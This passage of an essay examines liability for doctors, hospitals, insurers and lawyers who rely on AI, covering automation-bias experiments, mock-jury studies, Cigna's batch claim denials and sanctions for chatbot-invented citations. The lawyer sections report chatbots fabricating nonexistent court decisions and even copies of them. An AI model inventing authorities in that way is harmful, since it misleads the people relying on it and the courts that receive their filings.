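State legislatures have begun to regulate the doctor's role. In 2026 California passed a law that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI, according to *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* by KFF, a health policy organisation. KFF also counts at least five states that restricted AI in mental health care that year, generally by requiring a licensed person to provide therapy. Because such laws keep a human in charge, there is still a person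 who can be blamed. But California's law also places a duty on the facility, so a hospital that disciplined doctors for overruling its software would presumably break the law.

The boards that license doctors have less specific guidance. Their national federation convened a group in October 2026 to start drafting recommendations on clinical AI, but individual boards will not have to follow them. Until her board adopts more detailed guidance, a doctor who relies on AI has to work out for herself what its general rules on competent care require.

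The AMA wants to move liability away from doctors. A policy it adopted on 9 November 2026 calls for laws that protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Vendors would be liable for defective products, and hospitals or insurers that required doctors to use a particular tool would be liable for harmful errors. The AMA also wants to protect doctors who decline to use AI or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

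Part of this is fair. A doctor who can't verify a tool's inputs, and whose hospital insists she use it, is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It also makes sense for vendors to pay for defects that only they can fix. But most American courts have been reluctant to hold software developers liable for defective products in health care, largely because a doctor makes the final decision. Price, Gerke and Cohen add that the developer of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review is largely immune from such claims in state courts. Few developers have this immunity so far, because almost all AI devices have gone through a less strict review.

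The protection for doctors who reject advice is harder to defend. If a system correctly flags a bleed in the brain and the doctor dismisses the flag without looking at the scan again, the product has no defect and the vendor owes nothing. A broadly worded law would protect the doctor too, leaving the patient with nobody to sue. A better law would protect only doctors who had considered the advice and recorded a reason for rejecting it.

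The AMA's own framework for AI systems that perform clinical tasks, released in October, suggests a fairer principle. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under that principle, a doctor who ignores a warning she could easily have checked should be held accountable.

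### What hospitals should owe

Hospitals already have to pay for the negligence of doctors they employ, and sometimes of independent doctors whom patients reasonably take to be hospital staff. But the patient must prove that a doctor was negligent. If no reasonable doctor could have caught the system's error, the patient needs a claim against the hospital itself.

The most promising basis is a hospital's existing duty to check its doctors' competence before admitting them to its staff and at regular intervals afterwards. Price, Gerke and Cohen suggest that courts could treat the purchase of an AI system similarly, requiring the hospital to review the system's past errors and certification and to repeat the review from time to time. They doubt that courts will require the hospital to supervise every recommendation as the system makes it.

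The main objection comes from *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico case about jaw implants. The court warned that requiring hospitals to investigate the implants they supplied could raise costs without making patients much safer. A hospital would only repeat the FDA's work, with far less data. The court did not decide whether hospitals had this duty.

This objection is weaker for AI, because a tool that works well elsewhere may fail on a particular hospital's patients, and the hospital has the records to find out. But small hospitals have too few cases to test a tool reliably. Suppose a tool detects 90% of brain bleeds and a hospital sees 20 a year. The tool will miss two a year on average, but in about 13% of years it will miss four or more by chance alone. The hospital therefore could not tell from one bad year whether the tool was faulty. Small hospitals should be allowed to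 pool their results or rely on tests at similar hospitals, while large ones should have to test tools on their own past cases.

A duty to train staff is easier to justify, because training is a small burden. Doctors need to know which patients a tool is for, how often it raises false alarms and what information it doesn't receive. Somebody at the Albertville clinic should have known that a program for people in their fifties could not rule out an inherited defect in a man of 29.

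Giving doctors enough time is the most expensive of these precautions, but the others achieve little without it. Suppose a hospital's doctors read 3,000 scans a month and disagree with the software on 5% of them. Spending ten extra minutes on each of these 150 scans takes 25 hours, or $5,000 at $200 an hour. If the second look prevents one missed diagnosis a month that would have cost a patient $100,000, the Hand formula clearly requires it. A hospital that sets a quota too high to leave time for these checks is acting much like Uber when it removed the second operator from its test cars, and it should bear most of the blame for what its doctors miss.

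Heavier liability could discourage hospitals from adopting useful tools, as Price, Gerke and Cohen illustrate with invented numbers. In their example, doctors, hospitals and developers share the cost of 150 injuries equally, so each pays for 50. If hospitals adopt an AI system, they become liable for the doctors' share as well as their own. If the system cuts injuries to 60, hospitals pay for 40 and are better off. If it cuts them only to 90, hospitals pay for 60, ten more than before, so they have a reason to reject the system even though it would prevent 60 injuries. A duty to validate, train and allow time deters hospitals less, because a hospital that takes these precautions does not have to pay for every remaining error.

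### Discipline, lawsuits or insurance

A medical board can discipline a doctor who habitually approves AI output without reading it, even if no patient has been injured. But it can't fix a quota or a badly chosen tool, because boards license doctors and generally have no power over the hospital's software. Discipline is best reserved for doctors who had the time and information to check the output and repeatedly didn't.

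Malpractice suits compensate patients and let courts work out what counts as reasonable use of AI. They also give doctors a reason to keep records. English judges may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep, and Berz argues that they should do the same when a hospital can't show what its system recommended or how the doctor responded.

Lawsuits enforce the duty unevenly. A patient may never learn that a system flagged her tumour, since American law usually does not require doctors to disclose that they used AI. The threat of a lawsuit can also make doctors too cautious. Michael Bernstein, who studies how mock juries react to AI, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

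Insurers can act before anyone is harmed, and can put pressure on hospitals as well as doctors. Medical Economics reports that some American malpractice insurers already cover practices that rely heavily on AI only for FDA-approved uses. Some European insurers set higher deductibles or pay out less when a hospital uses an unvalidated tool. A developer can also take on the risk itself. Digital Diagnostics, which makes a system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. Buyers can take this as some evidence of how much the company trusts its product.

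Insurance is probably the best of these methods for validation and training, because an insurer can ask for test results and training records before it sets a price. It is less reliable for deciding when doctors should defer. Insurers lose money on successful claims, but an injury that leads to no claim costs them nothing. As long as courts protect doctors who provide ordinary care, an insurer saves money when doctors reject unusual advice, even if following it would have injured fewer patients. Only courts or legislatures can correct that incentive, by changing the standard of care.

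## Radiologists with AI: reading experiments and mock juries

Whether it is fair to blame a doctor for missing an AI system's mistake depends partly on how often competent doctors catch such mistakes. Researchers have tested this mostly on radiologists, because AI has spread further in radiology than in most other fields of medicine. Other researchers have asked ordinary people to judge doctors in invented malpractice cases. These mock jurors are harshest on a radiologist who overrules a correct alert, but radiologists reading mammograms seem most likely to go wrong when the software gives no alert.

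### When the software is wrong

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had made the suggestions up. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports how often the radiologists put a mammogram in the right category on the standard scale of suspicion:

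| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it does not measure how often this happens in hospitals. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

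AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to mark a cancer. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. False alarms did much less damage, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). That makes sense, because a reader can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but to find an unmarked cancer she has to search the whole image as if she had no AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

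An AI's false alarms mislead inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

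The AI's error rate was closer to what a hospital might see in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of them. Most of these matches are not clear evidence of deference. Only 32 readings in the whole trial went from right without the AI to wrong with it, so at least 61 of the 93 were wrong without it too, presumably because some cases are hard for both pathologists and the AI. Another 477 readings went from wrong without the AI to right with it.

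A court should not assume that a doctor who agreed with a wrong AI result deferred to it. Proving that she did requires some evidence of what she would have concluded alone.

Radiologists tend to do better with AI overall, despite automation bias. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

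Some doctors are also good at resisting wrong advice. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and was right in 76 of them. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI on her own doesn't have the support of a majority. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from AI than from a colleague, though they also dismissed a few correct AI findings.

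Radiologists who use AI daily can be very sceptical of it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. People don't always behave as they say in surveys, but the radiologists' experience with AI may also explain why these answers differ from Dratsch's results. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas only 12 of the 65 surveyed thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable.

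### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, often with sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the model's answer with its citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

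The citations made a large difference in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. She gave up her correct answer in only 2 of 25 cases when she judged that none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in 15 of 23 when at least one seemed to. A careful supervisor ought to check sources, yet here checking them went along with more mistakes.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have been more easily convinced by its citations. Even so, a court shouldn't assume that a doctor could reliably detect the error by reading the citations.

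Training doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes either. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong advice from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

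Doctors can also make poor use of good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked poor questions.

### Losing the skill to check

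A supervisor who relies on AI every day may get worse at the work she is supposed to check. The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

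That is a drop of about a fifth, but Sánchez rightly treats it as an early signal, because the study had no comparison group and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just less attentive without the software, or whether the effect lasts.

If the effect is real, it creates a problem for negligence law. The standard of care doesn't fall because one doctor is out of practice, so she would be liable for a miss that her hospital's routine had made more likely. The hospital is better placed to prevent this, since it could schedule regular work without AI and compare the results with earlier ones. Sánchez proposes such audits but admits that nobody yet knows how often they would be needed.

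### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein, the Brown University psychologist who worries that AI will make doctors order unnecessary scans, led the main study of how jurors might see these cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the method. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a sign of lung disease, with terrible results for the patient, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. They all judged the same mistake, but the researchers randomly varied what they learned about the AI. Brown University and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) give the share who sided with the patient:

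| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34% | 56% |
| AI detected it | 73% | 79% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. A fifth group read that the AI had detected the problem and learned what share of its alerts are false. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says knowing the error rate made people more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly contradicted the AI.

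An AI that also missed the problem barely helped the radiologist's defense unless participants learned the AI's error rate. The difference between the first two rows is too small to rule out chance. But when the AI had detected the problem, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for lung cancer.

This penalty is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who gets an alert should look harder than one who doesn't. Under the Hand formula, the alert raises the probability of harm and so justifies more precaution. But the participants weren't asked whether the radiologist had looked hard. They knew that she had disagreed with the software and that the software was right.

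Jurors may also penalise a doctor for rejecting an AI system's treatment advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described an ovarian cancer patient whose doctor consulted an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

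Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Higher ratings mean less risk of liability:

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
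|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The doctor was safest from liability when accepting the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and least safe when rejecting it. But when the AI recommended the unusual dose, a doctor who gave the standard dose instead was no safer than one who followed the AI. This contradicts malpractice doctrine's prediction that ordinary care is always the safe choice. Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability may discourage the use of AI less than legal scholars feared.

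The newer results are weaker. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting advice to give the standard dose shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. Tacconelli and colleagues call the pattern robust, but that is true only of its direction. In a real trial, expert witnesses would also tell jurors what most doctors do, which might restore some of the protection that ordinary care gives doctors.

### One correct alert among many false ones

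The penalty for overruling a correct alert would be easier to defend if most alerts were correct. But as in Berz's mammogram example, most alerts can be false when the condition is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital takes 10,000 head scans a year and 5% of them show a bleed. Its software detects 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of the other scans. A radiologist then reviews every alert:

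| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| AI alerts | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Alerts the radiologist dismisses | 20 | 900 | 920 |

Only 32% of the alerts are correct. The radiologist dismisses 920 alerts and is right about 900 of them, or 98%. Those 900 patients are spared a false diagnosis, and none of them sues. A jury would see only one of the 20 wrong dismissals, and would learn that the software had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it.

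Real figures are similar. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, at least one of the five readers (two radiologists and three algorithms) suspected a bleed in 385 of 3,902 scans, and 176 of those had one. Some tools are much worse. Sánchez cites a test of a system that hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

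A low share of correct alerts doesn't automatically excuse the radiologist. If she had ordered another test for all 920 patients, she would have tested 46 people for each extra bleed found. At $500 a test, this costs $23,000 per bleed, far less than the cost of irreversible brain damage, so the Hand formula would require the test if money were the only burden. But another test can also delay treatment. In Bernstein's brain-bleed case, the patient seemed to be having a stroke, and the doctors wanted to rule out a bleed before giving a drug that dissolves clots. Delaying the drug can damage the brains of patients who have no bleed, and they are the large majority of the 920.

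Having a colleague quickly check the dismissed alerts is a better precaution. In the comparison of three algorithms, the AI flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and the second radiologist found 16 of them. If a colleague did as well in the invented hospital, she would catch about 13 of the 20 bleeds. Checking all 920 dismissed alerts at five minutes each would take 77 hours a year, which costs about $15,000 at $200 an hour. A hospital that could easily arrange this and didn't would deserve more of the blame than the radiologist.

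### Telling jurors the error rates

The simplest way to correct jurors' impression is to tell them how often the software is wrong. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked with Bernstein, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple facts such as a false positive rate can strongly influence how jurors see liability. Bernstein suspects many people think AI is magic and gets everything right.

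Disclosing an error rate is easy, but the choice of rate matters. In the invented hospital, the software clears 8,600 scans and misses 50 bleeds among them, so its false omission rate is about 0.6%. Bleeds are rare, so even software that never flagged anything would have a rate of only 5%. A juror who hears the 0.6% may conclude that if such a reliable system missed the bleed, no radiologist could have found it. This may be why the figure fell from 50% to 34% in Bernstein's study, but that inference would be a poor reason to excuse a radiologist who had missed something obvious.

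If the AI flagged the scan, jurors should hear what share of its alerts are false, preferably at the same hospital and for similar patients. They should also hear how often this radiologist was right when she dismissed an alert. A hospital could work that out from later scans and diagnoses, but only if it keeps the records.

### Reading the scan first

In a second study, Bernstein's team tested whether people judge a radiologist differently for reading a scan twice instead of once. In both versions of the story, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was none. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74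 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI.

Participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice or for forming an opinion independently of the software, and the study can't separate these two explanations. The difference matters in practice because a second look after the alert is easier to organise than an unaided reading of every scan.

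An unaided first reading might also prevent mistakes, since the doctor forms an opinion before the software can influence it. Bernstein and his colleagues consider this likely in theory, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* But the dermatology physicians also recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, and they still abandoned 23 correct ones. Reading first still shows when a doctor changed her mind.

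If the unaided reading adds one minute to each of 10,000 scans a year, it takes 167 hours. The record can also hurt the doctor. If she correctly writes "possible bleed", then sees that the AI found nothing and changes her report to "normal", a jury will probably judge her more harshly than if she had never suspected anything. That would often be fair, because she gave up a correct finding without a good reason.

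### Keeping, deleting or explaining the AI's output

A hospital could also delete the AI's results so that no juror ever sees them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested how this affects the reading itself. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether the patient needed a CT scan. The researchers faked the AI's results and made 12 of them wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists went wrong on those 12:

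| Condition | Cancers missed (4 cases) | Needless follow-up (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, suspicious areas outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists ordered slightly fewer needless scans when they believed the AI's result would be deleted. They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues infer that radiologists are less willing to contradict the AI if its result will be kept on record. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-jury studies, explains the fear in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026): "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This caution causes patients anxiety and leads to extra tests.

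Deleting the AI's results is still a bad remedy. It reduced needless follow-up by only 5.5 points, and it would destroy evidence that an injured patient needs. It would also hide a radiologist's good decisions along with her bad ones. Some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. Keeping them is fairer if the court also learns how many similar alerts were false.

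Dratsch suggests in Imaging Technology News (2023) that doctors may defer less to AI if they feel accountable for their own decisions. Bernstein's experiment also casts doubt on this proposal, because the radiologists deferred more when the record could expose a disagreement. The proposal and the finding are compatible if the hospital also reviews cases in which a doctor agreed with a wrong AI result, since without that review agreeing is always the safer choice.

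Outlining the suspicious area seems more promising. It reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, although the radiologists always did this version last, when they had already seen each X-ray three times. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, a simulation with six breast radiologists, highlighting the parts of the image behind the AI's result similarly cut automation bias from 36% to about 17% of the cases with planted disagreements. But explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the citations did in the dermatology study. A highlighted spot on a scan is probably safer than a citation because the doctor can check it directly against the image.

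### From vignettes to verdicts

The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. Until courts decide more such claims, short invented cases, or vignettes, are the best evidence of what jurors might do.

Mock-jury experiments are better at showing which facts influence jurors than at predicting who will win. Bernstein's participants read a summary online and heard no expert explain how visible the bleed was. Such testimony could have mattered more than anything about the AI. They also answered alone. *Diverging Decisions?*, a study of verdict procedures, used a more realistic method in which mock jurors gave their own opinions and then had 30 minutes to agree on a unanimous verdict.

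Deliberation could increase the effect of the workflow. If each of 12 jurors independently had the same chance of siding with the patient as Bernstein's participants, a majority would initially favour the patient in about 94% of juries after a single reading and 47% after a double reading. If the initial majority usually prevailed, a 22-point gap in individual judgments would become a 47-point gap in verdicts. But good expert testimony about false alerts could shrink the gap before the jurors voted.

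Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the studies are relevant to those too, because lawyers and insurers base their offers on what they expect a jury to do. If insurers expect jurors to punish a radiologist for overruling a correct alert, they will pay more to settle such cases, and hospitals may respond by pressing radiologists to agree with the software.

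## Insurance doctors and lawyers who signed without checking

A radiologist who misses a software error has usually at least looked at the scan. But doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly signed hundreds of thousands of denials without opening the patients' files, and lawyers around the world have cited fake court cases generated by chatbots. Reading a file before signing a denial, or looking up a case before citing it, doesn't require fast reactions or hours of unbroken vigilance. Hardly anyone disputes that these duties are fair, so the main problem is how to enforce them.

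### How Cigna denied claims in batches

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justify payment for each. When a clinic sends a bill, software checks the codes for the test and the diagnosis against this list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.

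In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published figures from Cigna's internal records. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, but even at 12 seconds per claim, ten times the reported average, a doctor could not have read a medical file.

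One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. Individual review therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible decision.

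PxDx was an algorithm, since it followed a fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list, but it was not AI in the sense of a system that learns from data. Cigna (2023) described it as "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)", wrongly denying that it was an algorithm. Whether PxDx counts as AI hardly affects the doctor's duty. She was supposed to check its output before it cost somebody money, and simple software can also be wrong about a patient.

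Cigna's other arguments are better. It wrote in a public reply that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, and that patients have already had the treatment before the review. A clinic can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and clinics in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for it. Cigna also says that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

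The 94% figure doesn't show whether anybody read the other 6%. Cigna also compares itself with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, which automatically rejects wrongly coded bills with no doctor involved. But ProPublica notes that Medicare does not reject them on medical grounds, whereas Cigna told van Terheyden, in a doctor's name and with the doctor's signature, that his test was "not medically necessary". Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it for that reason. If Cigna believed that a doctor's review added nothing for such simple tests, it could have asked regulators to drop the requirement.

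The Hand formula can justify skipping the review of a small claim, but not denying the claim without one. Former executives said that processing a denial properly, with a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests themselves. Spending $300 on a review to prevent a possible $300 mistake isn't worthwhile. But Cigna could have avoided the mistake for less by paying the bill, as it had previously done for many of these tests. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and expected to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

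### The lawsuits against Cigna

Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their legal claims in March 2025 and let others proceed. He accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because it had not denied their insurance claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Other patients who receive a denial letter face the same difficulty, because they can't tell whether a doctor read their file or even which system rejected the claim.

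By August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would have until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent other customers as a class, and written arguments on that question would continue until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027.

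A similar class action began in Connecticut in November 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it was based on a "misleading" news article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The suit was still pending in August 2026, and the two sets of plaintiffs were sharing depositions. More than three years after ProPublica's report, no court had held a trial on whether doctors may lawfully sign denials this way.

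### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California already required a licensed clinician to make such denials, and at Cigna a licensed doctor did sign them. The state therefore had to specify what the clinician must do before signing. Its governor approved SB 1120 on 28 September 2024, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a competent clinician may decide medical necessity, "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history, where it applies, and individual circumstances.

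The law covers "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system isn't AI. It also covers reviews done after treatment, like PxDx's. Regulators may inspect the software and fine a health plan for each failure, and a wilful violation is a crime. But the law limits how long a plan may take to decide and sets no minimum time for the review, so a doctor who glances at a summary could claim to have considered it.

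More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in coverage decisions, seven of them passed in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Nebraska forbids denials based solely on AI output, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). An insurer could argue that a doctor's click satisfies this rule, because the decision then rests on both the software and the doctor. Arizona's law is harder to evade. It requires a physician to conduct an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment", Fox News reports. Utah will also require independent medical judgment from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

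Maryland relies more on numbers. Since June 2026, insurers there have had to report every quarter how many claims they denied, for which kinds of service and whether software was involved, and the state can investigate a sharp rise in denials (Holland & Knight, 2026). Such a report could have exposed Cigna's decision to add the nerve test, but it would be less likely to expose a doctor who has denied claims without reading them at the same rate for ten years.

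### Lawyers who cited invented cases

A lawyer who signs a brief in an American federal court certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, as far as a reasonable inquiry could establish, so he has to read the cases he cites. Chatbots make this duty easier to neglect because they can produce a plausible case name, court and quotation for a decision that does not exist.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline and cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the two lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The entry on the case in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* notes that he punished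 them less for the original mistake than for standing by it.

English judges have relied more on the lawyers' regulators. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a barrister representing a homeless man against a London council cited five fake cases. One judge ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court then referred her to her regulator and warned that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also said that the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers do so.

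Some later penalties have been much heavier. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases in a New York lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more fake ones after the judge demanded an explanation. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to an opposing lawyer, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The judgment is troubling because the client lost the case over a brief it had no practical way to check. The client may be able to sue the lawyer, but that means another lawsuit.

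Courts have also suspended lawyers from practice. The federal appeals court for the western states suspended a lawyer for six months in June 2026 over a brief with invented material and false statements about his use of AI, and the immigration courts then suspended him too (Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026)). In November, Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases. She had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in judgments (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)). Her suspension therefore doesn't show what penalty the fake cases alone would have brought.

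### Have heavier penalties helped?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill. Earlier counts come from Charlotin's own page, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*:

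| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 11 August 2026 | 1,870 | 4.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.2 |

The total number of cases keeps growing, but the pace has been almost constant since the end of 2025. Lawyers and litigants probably used AI more over the same months, so the steady pace could mean that a smaller share of users failed to check. The harsher penalties of 2026 might be one reason.

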